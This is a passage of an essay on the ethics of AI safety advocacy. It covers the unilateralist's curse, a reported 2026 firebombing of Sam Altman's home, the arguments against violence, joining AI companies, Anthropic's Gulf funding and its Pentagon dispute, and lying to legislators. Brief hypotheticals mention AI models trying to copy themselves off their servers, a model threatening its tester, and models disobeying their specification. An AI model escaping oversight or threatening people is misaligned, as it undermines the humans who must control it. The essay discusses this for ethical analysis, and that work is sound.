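But knowing such a rule isn't enough. Yudkowsky's essay was fourteen years old when Hubinger linked to it in a post whose title called fraud in the service of effective altruism unacceptable, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. An anonymous commenter in the discussion *Scott Alexander on Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX and Effective Altruism* complained that the movement's thinkers always leave themselves exceptions. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had qualified his statement with "in the vast majority of cases", and Yudkowsky had limited his to humans.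 The complaint is fairer as a criticism of MacAskill, because advocates are human and can't claim Yudkowsky's exception.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with no selfish motives would break rules too often if each acted on their own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any member of a group can do something that affects everyone, whatever the others think. Suppose 20 people could each take a drastic step that would in fact do harm, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 per cent.

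The chance that at least one person makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each person's independent chance of making it and *N* is the number of people. If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance is 23 per cent with 5 people and over 99 per cent with 100. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. The most optimistic estimate in the group determines the outcome, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

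One of the paper's examples is Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. But when war broke out, he feared a German bomb and so confided in colleagues, which started Britain's own bomb project. He later thought his fear had been exaggerated.

The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. AI safety advocates read the same forecasts and talk to each other, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together. This lowers the chance that at least one of them goes wrong on any given occasion, but it also means that friends' approval gives an advocate little reason to trust a drastic plan.

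Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They can pool their evidence first. If they can't, each can suppose that she is the most optimistic of those who could act, and ask whether the plan still looks good. In one version of the model, each member of a group of four should wait until the estimated benefit is as large as a typical error in the estimate, whereas someone on her own could act on any estimated benefit. People can also defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote, even an imaginary vote, while still thinking the majority is wrong. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar the next year could agree on guidelines.

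The obvious counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported the leak. They admit that history may not favour their principle, since mavericks have brought about much of what people now call progress, but answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds a reply on this admission.

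Widening the vote helps separate cases that AI safety advocates care about. An employee who reveals that her company hid a dangerous test result might lose a vote among her colleagues but win one among the public. A campaigner who invents a test result can't put his plan to a public vote without revealing that the result is fake.

In the discussion of *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, the post's writer agreed that the unilateralist's curse affects people who don't learn from what others do. Someone who notices that nineteen capable people have held back, and wonders what they know, has already begun to avoid it.

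### Attacks on AI companies

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told security he would burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, among other crimes.

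The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" (Henrys, *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*). Its author wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. Police were still looking for a possible accomplice in June (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, so no court had tested the charges by then (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). OpenAI had also locked down its San Francisco office the previous November after a man threatened it (HNGN, *Man Charged With Attempted Arson and Murder After Throwing Incendiary Device*, 2026).

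PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which both campaign on AI risk, condemned the attack. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama wasn't a member but had posted on its online forum two years earlier, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). Three days after the attack, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), the fullest argument against violence from someone who thinks extinction is likely.

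Yudkowsky argues that violence wouldn't work. Companies would replace any executive who was killed or lost his nerve, and researchers would move to other firms. If governments shut down one company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only delay the same outcome slightly, whereas stopping one coal plant leaves the air a little cleaner. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which fails however certain the diagnosis is. He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often, and that violence loses a movement the sympathy of the public and politicians.

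He chose this argument because it should persuade even people who don't care about morality. But it leaves readers free to use violence if they disagree about its effects, and several commenters did disagree. One pointed out that former members of the Weathermen, an American group that bombed government buildings in the 1970s, now hold comfortable university posts. Others brought up the American Revolution. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protest was 80 per cent confident that violent protest doesn't work. Another replied that hardly anyone would publish a paper finding that it does. Another commenter thought the puppy example missed the attacker's reasoning, since Altman really is helping to cause what the attacker fears.

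Yudkowsky has the stronger case on the facts, because AI research doesn't depend on any one person. But it would still be dangerous to let each frightened person decide from their own reading of history whether an attack would help. If 10,000 people were desperate enough to consider an attack, and each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of deciding that it would help, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63 per cent. Campaigners can't eliminate that risk by arguing about effectiveness, and a single attack can discredit all of them. This is a good reason to state the prohibition on violence without exceptions. Alexander's final test also supports the prohibition, since AI companies are not sending people to burn down campaigners' homes. And Altman would have a complaint against his attacker even if the attack had slowed AI down.

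After the attack, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". Yudkowsky replies to such criticism that leaders should ask their followers to behave, and do, but that no movement can stop every disturbed person, and people must be free to discuss a danger to everyone. Under Weber's ethic of responsibility, campaigners can't call such attacks unforeseeable. But they would also have to answer for the results of staying silent, so they can reasonably keep describing the danger as long as they rule out violence every time it comes up.

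### Why a treaty is different

Yudkowsky also supports force, but lawful force used by governments. He proposes a treaty that would gather the chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. In *Time* magazine in 2023 he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Opponents have said that this amounts to calling for attacks on data centres. He answers that lawful force is predictable and avoidable, and comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn. People who pay their taxes, for example, can expect the police not to shoot them. If North Korea built a secret data centre, other governments would tell it exactly what would happen unless it stopped. The victims of a firebombing, by contrast, have no rule they could follow to be safe.

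One commenter accepted all this but denied that it separates states from everyone else. The commenter argued that Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because it kept to norms that the king was breaking, and that plenty of states use violence capriciously. That seems right, and it means that a government's order isn't enough to make an airstrike acceptable. A country that bombed a foreign data centre on its own judgement would be in the same position as any other unilateralist. A treaty deals with the unilateralist's curse because many governments have to agree on the rule before anyone uses force, and they publish it.

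The people inside the building may have had no say in any of this. A technician who works there because her government told her to can't avoid the strike as easily as the government can, and she has done much less to deserve it. Even if the strike were justified, it would wrong her. The governments that ordered it would have dirty hands, and so, to a lesser degree, would the advocates who had asked for the treaty.

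## May advocates work with companies and governments they think dangerous?

Advocates who ask for a treaty depend on governments to enforce it, and many depend on the companies they fear for a salary, a grant or an audience. In *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher (2023) describe the choice this creates for AI ethicists, who can use the power of the large technology companies to correct what they find wrong with the technology or look for ways to change things that don't rely on those companies. Using that power may strengthen what they want to correct. For example, someone who warns about social media on social media brings the platforms more traffic and advertising.

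### Borrowing the companies' power

Under virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, the ethicist should live by the values she advocates. If she doesn't, she may also lose the credibility she needs to persuade anyone. Under consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, working with the companies could be justified if it let her use their power, which is far greater than hers. But her presence may make their products more attractive, and the companies can point to her as proof that they take ethics seriously, which critics call ethics-washing. Under deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, the test is what would happen if every ethicist allied with the companies. The companies would grow more powerful, and nobody would effectively challenge the harm they do.

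The argument about a general rule also works in reverse, because under a rule of staying away the companies would lose their most worried employees. Sætra and colleagues accept that outsiders risk being ignored, and that full independence may be impossible when universities and independent institutes also take the companies' money. They favour pressure from outside, above all through government regulation, but conclude that combining it with pressure from inside is best. This is sensible advice for a movement, though it doesn't settle which side any particular person should choose.

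They also suggest an exercise that is more useful to an individual, in which she imagines challenging the company, privately and then in public, and asks whether it would resist, ignore her or punish her. Timnit Gebru made such a challenge at Google, where she worked on the ethics of AI. She co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models and was seemingly forced out of her job. She then founded an independent research institute.

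Sætra and colleagues expect insiders to become preoccupied with small technical problems, because a company's way of thinking shapes what its staff notice. But for someone worried about loss of control, the problem may be mostly technical. Nobody has solved alignment, and some of the relevant experiments need access to the newest models. A safety researcher therefore has a better reason to work at an AI company than an ethicist who objects to its whole business.

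### Compromise, complicity and spattered hands

Suppose an aid agency feeds refugees in a camp that a militia controls. If the agency accepts a worse site for its kitchen in return for permission to work, it makes an ordinary compromise, because it gets less than it wanted but wrongs nobody. If it pays the militia a fee at the gate, knowing that the money buys rifles, it is complicit, because it contributes to a wrong that someone else commits. If it promises to hide a family and then breaks that promise so that the camp can stay open, it commits the wrong itself, and it has dirty hands even if breaking the promise was right on the whole.

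The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein has studied a harder case, that of aid agencies in refugee camps in the Congo. Armed groups exploited the food and medicine the agencies provided. If the agencies stayed, they helped to prolong the fighting, and if they left, they abandoned people who were suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rubenstein denies that the agencies had dirty hands, since they didn't intentionally do harm to achieve good. She calls their hands "spattered" because other people's actions dirtied them.

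Spattered hands are hard to tell from complicity once an agency knows what is happening. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for aid agencies, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that someone can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, as long as she knows or should know that she is contributing to the wrong. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how much her help matters to it, how freely and knowingly she helps, and whether she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think complicity is sometimes the right choice. On their account, an agency that sees fighters steal its flour every week and keeps delivering it is complicit but may be justified.

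The philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it helps to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one built on cruelty and humiliation. He thinks people should never make such compromises, even for peace. AI safety researchers don't ordinarily agree to anything close to this.

### What a safety researcher contributes

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements about which of two results is better, in an attempt to align AI with human preferences. Companies later used the method to turn language models into helpful chatbots, which attracted enormous investment. So work that its inventors thought of as safety research probably sped up the development of AI.

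This looks like a case of spattered hands, but fighters steal the agency's flour, whereas a company hires a safety researcher, pays her and uses her work much as it planned to. Rubenstein's term fits an academic whose published method a company picks up better than it fits an employee like Evan Hubinger. If it is wrong for Anthropic to build what it builds, he is complicit, because he knows what the company makes, his team's work helps it release models with more confidence, and he is free to leave. His own contribution is small, though, and if the work is dangerous because the aim is to build more powerful systems as fast as possible, he doesn't share that aim.

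A researcher gets dirty hands when she does the wrong herself, for example by hiding a bad test result because she believes the company has to stay ahead. So does an executive who orders a training run he thinks reckless. Most of what an insider puts up with is much milder, and consists of ordinary compromises such as working on the company's priorities instead of her own or waiting three months for permission to publish.

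### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that specifies how its Claude models should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision and is unusually critical of his new employer.

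He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also believes nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he describes the best plan he knows as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He says that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let Anthropic or its rivals continue.

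He joined anyway, mainly because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help. He acknowledges a strong objection to the work itself, which is that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their specification, however well it is written. He answers in part that some danger also comes from systems that do follow it, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. He also expects such documents to matter in ways nobody has foreseen.

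He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. A leading company can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, show the public alarming behaviour by those models, set good practices for its industry and press for regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the world without Anthropic, but adds that one must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead.

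Carlsmith argues that whether the company does net harm doesn't settle whether he should work there. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so joining a harmful organisation usually does harm. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, and he thinks Hubinger's does. His argument is correct about results. He grants that an act can have good results and still be wrong, and on that question he relies on a strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there.

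Carlsmith also tried to limit how the job could affect him. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else as long as he speaks only for himself. He intends to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and wouldn't be troubled by a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares. He published his criticisms partly so that nobody would mistake his taking the job for approval of everything the company does. Publishing them is a decent answer to the worry about ethics-washing, but it only reaches people who read the essay, and many more will hear only that a philosopher known for worrying about AI now works at Anthropic.

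Carlsmith can consistently think that nobody should be building this technology and that he can reduce the harm while others build it. One commenter was therefore unfair to write that his essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. The weaker point in his case is how much it depends on Anthropic's future conduct. He thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any argument for joining that assumes it will do the right thing at great cost to its business.

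Another commenter asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to drop out. According to a reply, a trust controlled three of the board's five seats as of November 2024, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules and then dismiss Amodei. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which seems unlikely to make dropping out easier.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

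Critics also object to how the company began. Amodei and several others who founded Anthropic in 2021 had worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic's researchers played "a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities". The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about building superintelligence now. He thinks the benefits can't currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for trying is that others may build it instead.

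The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway fails if nobody else would have, or if they would have done it much later. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that many of Dario Amodei's colleagues there doubted his plan to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once, and that some wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei wanted OpenAI to go as fast as possible and then delay the release to allow time to make the model safe. Instead, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 within months. Google's leaders refused to put comparable resources into one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them, and Chinese companies also began funding such models seriously only after ChatGPT. Hao concludes that no other company would have made the bet when OpenAI did.

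Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. Google had invented the underlying technique, and Geoffrey Irving was arguing inside DeepMind for larger language models before GPT-3 came out, but GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to spend more on them. If Amodei's team brought the race forward by even two years, safety research and legislation had two years less. The argument that someone else would do it is also much truer now than it was in 2019, partly because people acted on it.

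The replacement argument discounts the good an insider does as well as the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer at an AI company would do 10 points of harm by speeding up the race and 12 points of good by making its models safer. If she turned the job down, the company would hire someone who would do 9 points of harm and only 6 of good. She would do 2 points of net good and he would do 3 of net harm, so her joining improves matters by 5 points. But if a hundred equally careful people want the job, her replacement would do as much good and harm as she would. Her joining would then make no difference, and she should do almost any useful work elsewhere. This is more likely at Anthropic than at a careless company, because so many worried researchers want to work there. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may be absorbing too much of the field's talent and says he is "biting the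 bullet" by adding to it.

Even when it's true that someone else would do the job worse, that doesn't settle who is responsible. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops them, and if George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more eagerly. A consequentialist would tell George to take it. Williams thought this ignored the fact that George would spend his days doing what he most objects to. Carlsmith's position is easier, since his work at Anthropic is meant to serve a cause he already believed in. An engineer who takes a job making models more powerful only because somebody else would do it worse is in a position much closer to George's.

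If every company makes this excuse, the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but they would all be better off if everyone stopped. Some people argue that a company in this position should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow, and stop. Carlsmith replies that some rivals intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so stopping would not influence them. This is a good reason not to demand that one company stop alone, but it doesn't justify going as fast as possible, and it doesn't apply to a company that promises to stop if the others do.

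Coady's demand on people who plead necessity applies here too, so anyone who says that others would do it anyway should help make that untrue. Carlsmith supports global limits on AI development and thinks Anthropic should be ready to take part in them. The company's record is mixed. In 2024 it pressed California's legislators to weaken parts of a safety bill, SB 1047, and after they amended it, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that he would have pushed harder for regulation than the company did.

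### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a message obtained by WIRED, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. The company had refused money from Saudi Arabia a year earlier.

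According to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, Amodei estimated that the Middle East held more than $100 billion in capital and argued that refusing it would make it harder for Anthropic to stay among the leading companies. He wanted purely financial deals that gave investors no say in how Anthropic developed AI. The American Bazaar quotes him: "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are". Journalists pointed out that he had previously insisted that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* accused the company's leaders of abandoning the principles that were supposed to set it apart.

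Under Margalit's test, Anthropic did not make a rotten compromise by taking money from Abu Dhabi and Qatar, because neither government needed its shares to stay in power. Anthropic was complicit at most, and its contribution was probably small, since both governments were already extremely rich and could have invested in a rival. But the sums aren't trivial. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead Anthropic's funding round in February 2026 and had gained about $20 billion on paper when the shares went on sale that November. The Qatar Investment Authority is also a backer.

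Influence is probably the more serious problem. Even an investor without a vote has influence over a company that will need more money next year. Amodei's reasoning also has no obvious limit. Staying among the leaders costs more every year, so if that aim justifies enriching dictators now, it will justify a larger concession later. Someone who reasons this way should say in advance what he would refuse even if refusing meant falling behind. Amodei had ruled out giving the Gulf investors control, and seven months later he identified something else he would refuse.

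### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was already working closely with the US military when they fell out. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Officials used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. After months of negotiation, the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use", but Amodei refused to give up two limits on how Claude could be used.

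The first limit was on mass surveillance of people in the United States. He argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second limit was on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He said that these weapons might prove vital to national defence but that current AI was too unreliable for them. So he rejected mass domestic surveillance on principle, but his objection to the weapons could disappear once the technology improved.

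Amodei wrote that he could not "in good conscience" agree, which sounds like Weber's mature politician reaching the point where he can do no other. The Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a military supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He observed that the government was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) describes the final hours before the deadline. In March the government formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

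Some critics thought Amodei had refused too little. In an online discussion of the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, one effective altruist argued that liberal democracies should oppose all mass surveillance, not only that of their own citizens. Another agreed about surveillance but complained that Anthropic's critics ignored the hard trade-offs it faced. The first objection is sound, because a foreigner tracked by an AI system has the same complaint as an American. But an advocate negotiating with a government may reasonably defend a limit she has some chance of keeping, as long as she doesn't claim that the surveillance it still allows is harmless.

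Anthropic also gave some help willingly. Amodei said that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. If an operation was wrong, a company that knowingly helped to plan it was complicit, even if others made the decision. But a supplier that approved or vetoed each operation would be claiming a power over war that nobody had given it. General limits in a contract are a fair way to avoid both problems, since the customer knows about them before signing.

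Other critics thought Amodei had refused too much. OpenAI's Sam Altman indirectly criticized Anthropic, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms (Fortune, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that a company that forbids the use of its software to develop weapons or manage a battlefield is a risk to a military supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The limits Michael described are broader than the two Amodei described, and the two sides evidently disagree about what the contract terms ruled out.

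Amodei said that the Pentagon was entitled to choose other contractors and promised to help it switch. Altman's complaint would be strong if Anthropic had instead tried to stop the government from getting such systems elsewhere. A democracy can pass laws that bind a company, but that doesn't oblige the company to sell the government whatever the law allows. The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of two designations, ruling that it was punishment for Anthropic's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

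The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might well have "noble intentions", but held that the law depended on the company's conduct rather than its motives (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They worried that a supplier which trains its own limits into a model could later change the model to refuse other tasks. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory update it. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

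For advocates who work with governments, Anthropic's experience answers the exercise that Sætra and colleagues recommend. When Anthropic challenged its most powerful customer, the customer tried to punish it. Anthropic says that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars, though no court has confirmed the figure, and it still went on to one of the largest share sales in history. A small nonprofit that depended on one government contract might not have survived. Its staff should know this before they take the contract, because an organisation that couldn't survive refusing the government's later demands has in effect already agreed to them.

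Public warnings can cause trouble too, because advocates who persuade a government that AI is dangerous can't count on it to respond as they intended. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a think tank aligned with President Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for the court to side with the Pentagon.

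It is less clear that the refusal protected anyone. The Pentagon can buy from other companies, which may set no such limits, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in its war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Some researchers conclude that refusing military work only makes the systems worse, because the Pentagon will build them anyway with less careful people. But this argument has the same weakness here as at the AI companies, because every supplier can use it, and if they all act on it, the government never faces a refusal. At least the Pentagon's demand became public and went to court, which would not have happened if Anthropic had quietly signed.

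### Allies with other aims

Campaigners need politicians' votes, and some politicians who take AI risk seriously want other things that campaigners find appalling. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio; Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump; and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama.

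Philosophers disagree about whether such alliances are wrong at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams counted a "temporary coalition with the distasteful" among the morally disagreeable things politicians have to do. Neil Levy also thinks compromising with interests one abhors is part of ordinary political life. Coady doubts that much of this is immoral, and his doubt seems justified in the case of the superintelligence statement, since signing it alongside Bannon gave Bannon nothing to use for his other aims except perhaps a little respectability.

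The terms of a deal matter more when the campaigner gives something in return. Suppose a senator supports a treaty on AI and also wants to deport refugees to a country where they will face torture. A campaigner who testifies at his hearing on AI helps him very little with the deportations. If she raises money for his re-election, she helps with everything he does in office, and she is complicit in the deportations if he wins and carries them out. If he offers to put the treaty and the deportations into one bill and asks her to endorse it, her endorsement would directly support the deportations. That comes close to what Margalit forbids, and she should refuse to endorse the bill unless the treaty and the deportations can be separated.

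The alliance against Hitler shows how a shared aim can lead people to do something worse. Britain and the United States had strong reasons to fight alongside Stalin, whose government had killed millions of its own people. But in 1945 they also agreed to send back Soviet citizens whom their armies had freed or captured. They returned many by force, including people who begged to stay, although defeating Germany did not require it. Some of those returned were executed or sent to labour camps.

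A threat of extinction makes such limits harder to keep, because the campaigner can always say that nothing the senator does to refugees is as bad as the death of everyone. That is true, but she should weigh the deportations against the difference his support makes to the treaty. He may support it anyway because his voters want it, or drop it whatever she does for him. If he makes the treaty look like his party's cause, it could lose more votes from the other side than he brings. So she has practical as well as moral reasons to work with him only on the treaty, look for allies among his opponents, and keep criticising the deportations. If he will only work with people who stay silent about them, she can at least find that out before she owes him anything.

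## May advocates deceive the public or break promises?

A campaigner who stays silent about a senator's deportations to keep his vote hasn't lied, but she may have deceived people, depending on what they take her silence to mean. AI safety advocates disagree about such cases partly because they use "lying" to mean several different things.

### Lies, exaggerations and silences

The philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote a standard modern book on lying, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life* (Bok, 2006) explains that deceit also includes true statements and silences meant to mislead. Keeping a secret needn't deceive anyone, but a doctor who hides a cancer diagnosis from a patient can deceive as thoroughly as one who lies about it.

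Suppose an AI safety advocate privately thinks all work towards superintelligence should stop. She testifies to legislators about a test in which an AI model tried to copy itself to another computer in 2 out of 100 runs. If she says it happened in most runs, she lies. If she says that "AI models keep trying to escape", she exaggerates, because the legislators will misjudge how often it happens. If her main fear is loss of control, but she talks only about AI-designed viruses because she expects the legislators to find loss of control far-fetched, she stays silent about that fear. If a legislator asks what the law should do, and she recommends yearly safety reports without mentioning that she wants the work to stop, she softens her view to seem moderate. If she promised the company that ran the test to keep the result confidential until spring but publishes it in January, she breaks a commitment.

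How bad her silence is depends on what the legislators asked. If they invited her to talk about viruses, she has misled nobody, but if one of them asks what worries her most and she says "viruses" when something else worries her more, she has lied. Breaking her promise to the company is a different sort of wrong. Even if she meant the promise when she made it, she wrongs the company by breaking it, because the company relied on her word.

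Audiences may not share many advocates' assumption that leaving something out is less serious than saying something false. In *Meta-Honesty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky cites a paper reporting seven experiments with 3,883 participants. People choosing what to say often thought it more ethical to omit something than to tell a well-meant lie, while the people they were addressing often thought the opposite. The speakers paid more attention to how deceiving would hurt them, such as through guilt, while the listeners paid more attention to whether it helped or harmed them. Because the lies were meant to benefit the listener, the result doesn't show that voters would rather hear a lie than nothing. But it suggests that an advocate's relief at having said nothing false is a poor guide to how her audience will feel if they learn what she left out.

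### Weber on telling the whole truth

Weber thought that telling the truth without regard to the results could do harm. After the First World War some Germans argued that honesty required publishing all the documents about how the war began, especially those that incriminated Germany. Kurt Eisner, the socialist premier of Bavaria, had released extracts from diplomatic reports in November 1918. Weber complained that such publications were one-sided, and that one-sided confessions of guilt followed. He thought this obscured the truth, because people misused the documents and tempers rose. He thought only a thorough investigation by neutral people could do any good, and that any other procedure might harm a nation for decades.

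Weber objected to publishing only part of the truth and wanted a fuller and fairer account, so his argument doesn't defend lying. He also had a patriotic interest, since his own country stood to lose from the documents, and calls to wait for an impartial inquiry often benefit those with the most to hide. In the 1920s the German foreign ministry published its own large selection of documents, edited to weaken the charge of war guilt.

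The argument still applies to people who leak. Suppose an employee of an AI company finds a transcript in which a model threatens the person testing it. If she leaks only that page, newspapers will print the threat without the thousand harmless runs or the instructions that provoked it, and the public may understand the model less well than before. She would do better to release the whole test and its method. If she can't, and no outside body has the power to investigate, releasing the page may still be better than releasing nothing, provided she says what it leaves out.

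### A defence that strangers would accept

Bok accepts that some lies are justified, and she sees no difficulty in openly defending a policy of lying to persecutors who are searching for their victims. For other cases, she proposes that someone tempted to lie for a good purpose look for a truthful way to reach the same aim, set out the moral reasons for and against the lie, and then ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to those reasons.

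The public matters because a liar's own judgement is unreliable. According to Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, people planning a lie easily find good reasons for it, while people who have been lied to seldom think there were any. Bok's procedure therefore includes consulting "persons of all allegiances" as well as friends. An AI safety advocate can't ask legislators in advance whether she may deceive them, but she can ask a fair-minded acquaintance who thinks the risk is small. The false claim about the test would almost certainly fail Bok's procedure, because the advocate could have given the real figure and argued from it.

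Fullinwider also explains why a successful lie is unfair. It works only because most people tell the truth, so the liar benefits from a practice she leaves others to maintain.

Bok thinks people usually weigh a lie as a single event and overlook the risks that it may damage the liar's own judgement and reputation, discredit her profession, and weaken trust in general. Bok's example is the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960. President Eisenhower authorised a spokesman to say that the plane had been on a weather mission. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then produced a photograph of the captured pilot, and a Paris summit for which Eisenhower had great hopes broke up. Eisenhower eventually admitted that he hadn't foreseen "how high a price" the country would pay for the lie. The example is relevant to advocates of an AI treaty, because governments would have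 to believe one another about what their data centres were doing.

The chance of exposure can make a lie harmful on balance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lie like the one to senators considered earlier would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if it stayed hidden. If someone exposed it, legislators would stop listening to honest advocates too, and the risk would rise by 0.5 points. With a 30 per cent chance of exposure, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 points and the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points, so the lie raises the risk by 0.08 points overall.

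The lie leaves the risk unchanged if the chance of exposure is one in six, or about 17 per cent. Bok says that liars tend to overestimate their chances of escaping detection. If this one thinks the chance of exposure is 10 per cent when it is really 30 per cent, she will expect to lower the risk by 0.04 points but will raise it by 0.08. A 30 per cent chance isn't high for a lie that an organisation tells. If five colleagues know about it, and each has an independent 7 per cent chance of letting it out, the chance that at least one does is about 30 per cent.

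These numbers are invented, and if exposure raised the risk by only 0.2 points at the same odds, the lie would lower the risk slightly overall. So a consequentialist can't rule out every lie this way. Bok's test is harder to pass, because the legislators would have a complaint even if the lie worked and nobody ever found out.
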